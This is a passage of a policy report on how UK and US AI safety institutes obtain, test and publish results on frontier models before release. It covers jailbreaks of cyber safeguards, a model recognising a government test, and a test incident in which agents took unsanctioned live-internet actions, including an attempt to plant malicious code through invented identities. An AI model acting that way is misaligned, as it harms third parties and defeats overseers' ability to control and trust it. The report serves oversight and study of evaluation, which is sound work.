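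Institutes can also share results across borders. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. UK AISI listed shared access to models among the terms. A later technology agreement between the two countries, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, is vaguer. Its clause on the institutes covers best practice in measurement, better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a newer arrangement between Britain and Australia, which includes sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks.

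These descriptions leave it unclear whether an institute needs a developer's consent before sharing a result about the developer's model. The joint feedback planned in 2024 suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some sharing between the UK and the US. It is much less clear whether either company has accepted sharing with Australia. If the US government classifies a result, US rules determine which allies may see it, regardless of the company's preference.

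The public often first learns of an institute's test from the developer's system card, where the developer controls the wording and decides which findings to include. The developer can leave out an attack method because it is dangerous, or training details because they are trade secrets. It could also leave out a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell which reason applied. The institute might have a right to check the passage about its test before publication, but no public text grants that right.

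Finally, an institute can publish its own reports. UK AISI does so fairly often. CAISI did too until June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials told CAISI that month to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the June order. The Associated Press described the pause as still in place in November.

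The pause has had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI had no partnership with Moonshot to protect, and American officials have an obvious interest in publicising the faults of Chinese models. Even so, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in such models, although the AI Action Plan had told it to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate". Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Both men devoted much of their letters to Chinese models. Publishing results about American companies would test the government's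 commitment more, because those companies can withdraw their cooperation.

### The institute's account and the company's

UK AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 in its own words in spring 2026. It called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on its cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. OpenAI probably could not have produced that ranking alone, because it depends on giving the same tests to competitors' models. The comparison is more useful than a developer's assurance that outsiders tested the model to anyone checking a claim that it falls below a capability threshold.

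OpenAI and Anthropic are the main public source on CAISI's 2025 work with them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives no findings and directs readers to the companies' blog posts, which describe security improvements they made as a result of the work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* likewise describes what the two companies reported. UK AISI also took part and published its own post about the collaboration. The companies' posts describe what they fixed, but are a poor guide to any flaws that the testers reported and the companies did not fix.

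An institute that publishes its own findings can also report results a developer would rather not publicise. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By then, Astra had been on sale for more than three weeks. The announcement is good evidence that the institute will criticise a partner's model by name, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI saw a draft or could have asked for changes.

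The British government is more guarded about tests that the institute has not announced. In January 2026, a questioner in Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute aimed to publish results where those sensitivities allowed.

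Narayan was therefore keeping secret whether a test had happened at all, as well as its results. Seven weeks earlier, UK AISI had published findings from alignment tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Narayan could have repeated that without revealing anything new. A uniform refusal does help the government in one way, because if ministers confirmed the tests that were already public and declined to discuss others, each refusal would hint at an unpublished test.

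### The case for secrecy and its cost

Companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time, so they will share confidential information only with people they trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried private evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. One proposed remedy was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would not suit a government institute, which is useful partly because it tests competing models side by side, so the institute has to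 promise confidentiality instead.

Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. ExecutiveGov reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how testers got round a model's biological weapons filters, which others could copy. Software researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish after it is fixed. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far that approach suits AI safeguards. UK AISI has also published an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, so it evidently doesn't regard all such knowledge as too dangerous to share.

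Published tests are also easier to game. A developer could train a model on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and its score would be a poor measure of its ability. During OpenAI's own testing, Astra recalled an already known flaw, which shows how prior knowledge can inflate a result. Details of the test environment may be sensitive too. When UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated space for testing, the agent identified the institute by name despite the initial countermeasures. A model that can recognise a government test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

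These are good reasons to withhold tasks, attack methods and news of unreleased products, but much weaker reasons to hide that an institute tested a model already on sale. A rival would gain little from learning which version the testers had and when. Regular disclosure might make companies more cautious, since a model's absence would look bad. But Anthropic still gave UK AISI its Mythos model in April 2026, after the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of named Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024.

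Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted in principle that private evaluators should be able to publish their findings. Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with past dealings said that what the labs regard as trade secrets can overlap with evidence about a model's risk. Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that a METR team with employee-like access would publish its risk assessments. None of the public agreements with governments gives an institute a comparable right to publish.

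Without such a right, a lack of published findings is very hard to interpret. Transformer observed that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, even though CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model. Transformer took this as a sign that the British institute is better at finding flaws, which is plausible given its larger budget and staff. But the cards would also list no CAISI findings if CAISI had found serious problems and classified them, if the companies had chosen not to print them, or if CAISI had never tested the models.

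The cost of this uncertainty shows up in the earlier illustration, where a clean result from the strong test (nine catches in ten) cut the chance of a dangerous ability from 30% to about 4%. That calculation assumed that the reader knew the test had taken place and what it had found. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the institute tested the model at all and, if it found the ability, an even chance that the public would hear. The public would then learn of a real ability only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%, of the time. After silence, the chance that the model has the ability is

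0.3 × 0.775 / (0.3 × 0.775 + 0.7),

or about 25%, barely lower than before. If the institute confirmed that it had run the test and reliably published any such finding, silence about the result would bring the figure back down to 4%, with no change to the test itself.

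## Whether developers gave the pre-release access they promised

An institute may say nothing about a model because it never received the model. Since 2023, British ministers have talked as though the leading companies had promised early access to their models. The companies promised rather less than that, and the public record of the access they gave is incomplete.

### What the companies undertook

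The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement from a session at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken for frontier AI models developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. The companies accepted responsibility for devising and conducting their own safety tests, but they did not promise to hand an unreleased model to any government.

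The words "developed within their countries" are awkward for Britain because most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. Under the Bletchley wording, the US government is chiefly responsible for seeing that outsiders test those models, with other governments collaborating "as appropriate". Participants also recognised that a government has a duty to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country, and governments planned to share test results with such countries where they safely could. Neither the duty nor the plan gives the British institute a right to access a model before release.

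British officials soon described the outcome more strongly. In a press release, the UK government presented it as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. Six months later, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley".

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their "home governments" (for an American company, the US government). They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no government takes part.

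The developers' own frameworks add little to their promises of pre-release access. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company works with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. In its 2025 framework, Google aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk to the public that Google had not mitigated. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than its basic protections. The Google and Anthropic provisions involve informing officials about a model, which is less than letting testers use it, and none of the three companies' provisions is specific to Britain.

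The closest thing to a published promise of access for UK AISI is the "priority technical access" in Google's non-binding memorandum, which has no clause on testing before release. A developer that withholds a model from UK AISI may disappoint the British government, but it will rarely have broken its safety framework. Withholding the model does indirectly make adherence harder to check, because one fewer outsider can contradict the developer's threshold determination before release.

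### The record by model

The table lists what is known about access to particular models. "Before" means the institute tested the model before its general release, though selected customers may have had it earlier. "Unknown" means only that the evidence behind the table is inconclusive, and the institute may well have tested the model.

| Developer | Model and release date | UK AISI | US institute |
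|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | A frontier model, by early 2024 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original version, June 2024 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version, October 2024 | Before | Before |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | Before | Before |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | After, according to press reports | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Before | Unknown |
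| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before | Unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Before | Probably tested, timing unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Not tested before release | Unknown, though similar US bodies reportedly had access |
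| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Before | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Unknown, reportedly withheld | Unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | Unknown, reportedly withheld | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
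| xAI | All models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | All models | Unknown | Unknown |

The American column is mostly blank because CAISI has given the model's name and a date for few of its evaluations. The British column is fuller mainly because UK AISI publishes more and because companies often mention the institute in their system cards.

Even the British column is probably too favourable. When a company lets a government test its model, both have good reason to publicise it, but neither gains much by announcing a refusal. The two clearest cases in which UK AISI did not have a model in time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1, became widely known through the press.

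### From one unnamed model to joint reports

In its May 2024 progress report, the institute wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. It named neither the model nor the company. It also wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-release testing and promised to share more in due course.

Politico had published a gloomier account in April, reporting that OpenAI and Meta, which had both taken part in the Bletchley session, had not given the institute access to the models they were about to release. The two accounts are compatible because "engagement" can mean either giving the institute access, as one company evidently had, or still discussing it, as others were.

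The position was much clearer by the end of the year. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software development abilities, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after release. Anthropic had already announced in June that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, but the November report was the first the institutes themselves had published on a named model they had tested before release. Both reports came out after the release decision, so they were useful for checking what Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed, but the public had no chance to object beforehand.

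The tests came only a few months after the two companies reached agreements with the American institute. The agreements probably helped, although Britain received the models without having a published agreement with either company at the time.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It did not publish a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. According to TIME, the company had given the model to UK AISI only after the March release. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

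The critics had the stronger argument about publication. Google had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them, but for weeks people used a leading model without either piece of information. Even so, the case isn't conclusive, because the commitments set no deadline. The critics had a much weaker case on access, because no signatory had promised in Seoul to let the British government test a model before release. Google could therefore give the government the model late without breaking its Seoul commitments.

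The dispute also depended on what counts as a release. Google treated the March version as a trial and the June 2025 version as the finished product. If only the June version counts, the institute may have had the model in time. But anyone with an account could use the March version, and labelling it "experimental" would not have made a dangerous ability any safer. If a developer can decide afterwards which launch was the deployment, a promise of access "before deployment" does little to ensure that the institute can test a model before the public uses it.

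Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It gave UK AISI the model before release, according to the parliamentary question that Parallel Parliament recorded. Google signed its memorandum with the British government weeks after that release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism caused the change.

### xAI and Meta

Both companies took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments, but there is little else to report. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, declined to say whether either had given UK AISI early access to its latest models. He later listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies whose closed models Britain could test before deployment.

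The omission suggests that xAI and Meta were not giving the same access, but it doesn't prove it, since Narayan was not asked about them on that occasion. xAI has an agreement with CAISI, but Meta was not a party to the agreements announced in May 2026. At least some of Meta's models may also fall outside the Trump administration's newer review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that the process covers only models whose developers keep tight control of them, and contrasts those developers with Meta and Nvidia, which are working on open models. Early access arguably matters most for open models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

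### The minister's assurance of July 2026

Narayan was more forthcoming on 8 July 2026, when he appeared before MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, said that UK AISI had no legal power to demand models and was therefore "not testing any of these models". Narayan replied that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

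Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but that for recent ones "we have evaluated all the core frontier models across the companies that I mentioned".

The record up to that date largely supports Narayan's claim. UK AISI tested Gemini 3, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and in April it published its results for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. Maynard's broad claim was wrong. But "recent" and "core" are vague enough that Narayan could dismiss an untested model as too old or too minor to count, and nobody can check the word "all" without a list from the government.

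Maynard then raised the quality of the tests, saying that UK AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the companies' own safety documents, and offered to send the committee more detail.

Narayan called Britain's ability to get hold of models "very tenuous" and said that it depended on the institute's technical capability, not on statute, although he did not rule out legislation. The committee's chair had already said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan's assurance covered existing models and did not guarantee access to future ones.

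### The test incident later that month

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran a cyber evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that testers deliberately ran the models with open internet access and with some safety filters off, to see the most they could do.

Willison (2026), a software developer quoting the institute's August technical paper, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. These occurred in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities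 to win over a maintainer, who turned it down. The institute found no real-world harm.

Some of the responsibility lay with the testers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Once the institute noticed the activity, it declared an incident and ended the tests. The instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, however. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in October, replayed the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

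Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In a later simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the simulation does not predict how often this would happen in the real world. Still, with a rate of 30%, an outside tester would have had reason to want early access to Mythos 5.1.

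### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than eight weeks after Narayan's assurance, and UK AISI had not tested it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's original report that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access and that British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it lacked access to the model.

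The Financial Times described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless the March 2025 version counts only as a trial. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was a first for an Anthropic model. This may well be right, but the government refuses to say which models it has tested, so any "first" is difficult to confirm.

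On the same day, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1. Testing that version as a customer is a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as having additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, the areas in which UK AISI most needs to measure ability. Anthropic had judged the model to be below its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and UK AISI had no chance to test that judgement before launch.

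Anthropic gave no public reason. It wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

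That claim of a uniform policy should be treated with some caution, because the Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The two statements can both be true. OpenAI had announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, so the American testers may have finished early enough for UK AISI to test the model before launch. UK AISI may never have had that chance with Mythos 5.1. This order of events is a guess, since neither government has published its testing dates.

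Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, goes further and writes that the White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. The dates make this less certain. Butcher puts the order in September, but Anthropic launched the model on 1 September and must have decided who would test it before then. The explanation works only if the policy was already standing practice, as the American official suggested, rather than new in September.

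The other obvious possible explanation for the exclusion is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 embarrassed Anthropic and UK AISI's controls failed. Anthropic's pause on some external cyber evaluations makes a connection conceivable, but no source establishes one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the July findings.

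Two other facts suggest that American policy is the likelier cause, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had no part in the incident, also lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and received only the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. OpenAI still let the institute test Astra, even though an OpenAI model had also misbehaved in the British test.

### A reversal, but no promise

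After the Financial Times report, The Next Web suggested judging the matter by Anthropic's next frontier model. If the institute received it before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took Politico's report to mean that UK AISI would not get these models until American authorities had tested them, and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed this. Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to be complying with the White House request, but what OpenAI did is less clear.

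Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it was "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Brundage's point matters more to anyone relying on these tests to check a developer's claims. If UK AISI has to wait, the first government body to examine a model is CAISI, which has fewer people to do it and has largely stopped publishing since June.

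McBride's forecast soon looked too pessimistic. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described American developers as free to share models with UK AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan.

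Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September. If the US government's request did extend to Google, it conflicted with the only British memorandum that promises priority access. Google would then have had to choose between a non-binding commitment to the UK and a request from its own government.

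The reversal removed an obstacle but did not require any company to share. Anthropic's 5.2 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, when both companies were apparently free to give them to UK AISI first. This doesn't show that either company did, so the table lists both entries as unknown.

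## Testing time, model version and depth of access

A developer that gives an institute a model before release still largely decides how long the testers have, which version they get and how much of it they can see. Companies often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch, so testers must either start early on an older version or wait for the finished one and have less time to test it.

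UK AISI faced both problems with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Both products use the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, which has extra filters, and a few vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has the relevant filters lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which includes summaries written by the institute, UK AISI measured hacking ability on early checkpoints of the model. It attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber filters, and was still doing so when Anthropic released Fable 5.

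### How long the testers had

Outsiders rarely learn the full length of a testing window. For UK AISI's work on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the companies disclosed either how long particular steps took or no durations at all.

| What UK AISI tested | Time on record | What it left unfinished or open |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards | A few hours to a first jailbreak, then about two more days | Reliable jailbreaks for long attacks |
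| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | Six hours to develop a jailbreak | A check of the final safeguards |
| Mythos 5's hacking ability | Unknown | A firm conclusion about attacks on industrial control systems |
| GPT-5.5's hacking ability | Unknown | The upper limit, since scores were still rising at the largest computing budget |
| Mythos 5's alignment (whether it acts as intended) | Unknown | Risks other than sabotage of safety research |

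The Fable 5 case is the best documented. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack using software tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, and were still modifying their method. UK AISI called these "interim results from a compressed testing window". It also warned against using the hours spent to measure how robust the filters were, because its staff had to adapt their methods to an unfamiliar kind of test.

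Anthropic did not think its filters were perfect, but it expected them to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". If holding up means refusing every harmful request, a partial jailbreak within hours seems to count against that claim. If it means preventing complete attacks, the filters were still holding after two days and a few hours, but the published results end at about that point, too early to show whether they would have lasted several days.

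In 2024, UK AISI described how much time it wanted for each of three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results were worrying, staff would spend one to two weeks on more manual tests, which the institute considered necessary for meaningful conclusions. Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with trials on human users, could take several weeks. These estimates are two years old and may have changed, but by that standard the recorded work on Fable 5's filters was barely long enough for the quickest tier.

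Preparation can partly make up for short testing periods. UK AISI wrote that it designs its experiments, and even drafts the reports, before it receives a model. This works well for tests the institute has run before, but, as the Fable 5 testers found, it helps much less with a new type of product.

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose that a system has flaws, that testers find them at a constant rate, and that each flaw takes 40 expert-hours to find on average. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is

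e^(−*T*/40).

Testers working for 20 hours have about a 61% chance of finding none of the flaws that are there. At 120 hours, the chance is about 5%. The 40-hour figure is invented, and real flaws vary a great deal, but the calculation illustrates how little a short test that finds nothing can prove.

It also shows why the length of a testing period is hard to interpret without knowing how many people did the testing. One person working three eight-hour days puts in 24 hours and has a 55% chance of finding nothing. Five people put in 120 hours over the same three days and, if they don't duplicate each other's work, have a 5% chance of finding nothing. If they spend half of that time adapting their tools, the chance rises to 22%.

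Assuming a constant rate probably overstates what testers will find, because they tend to find the easy flaws first. Suppose the flaws in a given system are equally likely to take an average of 40 hours or 400 hours to find. Then testers will find nothing in 120 hours about 40% of the time, and in most of those cases the flaws will be the 400-hour kind, which an attacker with months to spend could still find.

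Computing power limits a test in much the same way. In its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI allowed the model up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), performance kept improving up to those limits. AISI has since reported that raising such caps changes both models' measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

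The number of attempts matters too. GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate was one in ten, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten tries, and with only five tries the chance of failing them all would have been 59%. With a slightly shorter test, the institute could easily have reported that GPT-5.5 was unable to complete the attack.

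Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that the country gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". That may be true of the early checkpoints of Mythos 5, but testing of Fable 5's finished filters was still under way at launch.

### Which version they tested

A test of an early checkpoint is better evidence that the released model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If the checkpoint has the ability, the released model probably does too, unless the developer deliberately trained it away, but later training may also have added abilities that the checkpoint lacked.

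UK AISI judged that the early checkpoints of Mythos 5 it tested could attack small, weakly defended company networks once they had a foothold inside. That finding very likely holds for the model Anthropic released. The same checkpoints failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, reaching two of the seven relevant milestones. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from this failure, which is even weaker evidence about what the released version can do.

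Anthropic had a similar problem with its own evidence. Some of its tests used the final version of Mythos 5, but its expert red-teaming and its trials on weapons scenarios used an earlier version trained not to refuse. Anthropic expected the final model's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar, but acknowledged that it had not compared the two directly. A modest gain late in training might not matter for a model far from a threshold, but it could change the answer in a close case. Anthropic described its judgement that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons as much less clear than for earlier models.

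In 2024, UK AISI considered making such substitutions routine by doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would resemble the planned release but be available sooner. This would ease the time pressure, but the institute admitted that nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be or how to check that results carry over.

Test results for safeguards apply less reliably to later versions than results for abilities do, because a company can rewrite a filter in an afternoon. The change may fix an old weakness, introduce a new one or do both. The spring 2026 test of GPT-5.5 illustrates the problem.

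UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks with many steps. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI for retesting had a configuration problem. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

This was one of the cases behind Charlie Maynard's challenge to Narayan at the July hearing. According to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, the minister replied, "I would dispute that AISI has not been able to evaluate the models," and pointed to the companies' safety documents.

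Narayan was right that UK AISI had evaluated GPT-5.5. It had measured the model's hacking ability and broken an earlier version of its safeguards. But Maynard had asked about the final configuration, and on that point the safety document Narayan referred to supports Maynard. UK AISI may have checked the final safeguards, but only after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

Outside red-teamers had also attacked OpenAI's safeguards, and the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks they had found. This does not show how the final version would fare against experts looking for new jailbreaks, and UK AISI had needed only six hours to defeat the earlier version.

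The episode left outsiders without an independent check on whether the repair had worked. It does not establish that OpenAI broke its framework, which lets the company judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

A later change can also make a completed test out of date. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. By 11 June, the company had replaced a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. The new safeguard sent flagged requests to an older Claude Opus model, so any tests of the original did not cover the one in use.

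Even on the same day, users may be using different systems. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answered instead. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal for blocked requests unless they had set up a fallback.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the test on the released version. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 for alignment, it compared the model with three older Claude models and reran every evaluation of those three on the versions Anthropic had released. Only the Mythos 5 results came from a pre-release checkpoint. A rerun comes too late to inform the original release decision, but it can show whether the earlier result still holds.

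### What each level of access allows

There is no agreed standard for how much of a system an outside tester should see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), uses three levels of access from earlier research. The table compares these with the access UK AISI and CAISI are known to have had.

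| Level | What testers get | What they can conclude | Known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries, basic documents | That an ability or a hole in the safeguards exists | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Grey-box | Some of the following: full reasoning, probabilities of possible next tokens, fine-tuning (extra training), more detailed documents | More about hidden abilities, and often why a model failed | UK AISI, for Mythos 5; CAISI unknown |
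| White-box | Weights, internal activity, training data, full development documents | Whether the model's internal workings fit its behaviour | Unknown for both |

Testers with black-box access can show that a model does something, but when it doesn't, they may struggle to tell whether it lacks the ability, refused, or was blocked by a filter. Developers can help by supplying a second version that rarely refuses. Access to this version doesn't fit clearly into any of the three levels, because testers use it through ordinary queries.

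OpenAI's account shows that CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before release. Both institutes had a more compliant version of the model, along with a checkpoint that OpenAI described as representative of the launch model. CAISI's experts generally probed the launch versions and switched to the more compliant one when a model refused a request.

Tests of the compliant version give a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past its defences or stole it, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do. UK AISI made this point about its GPT-5.5 results, as dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported.

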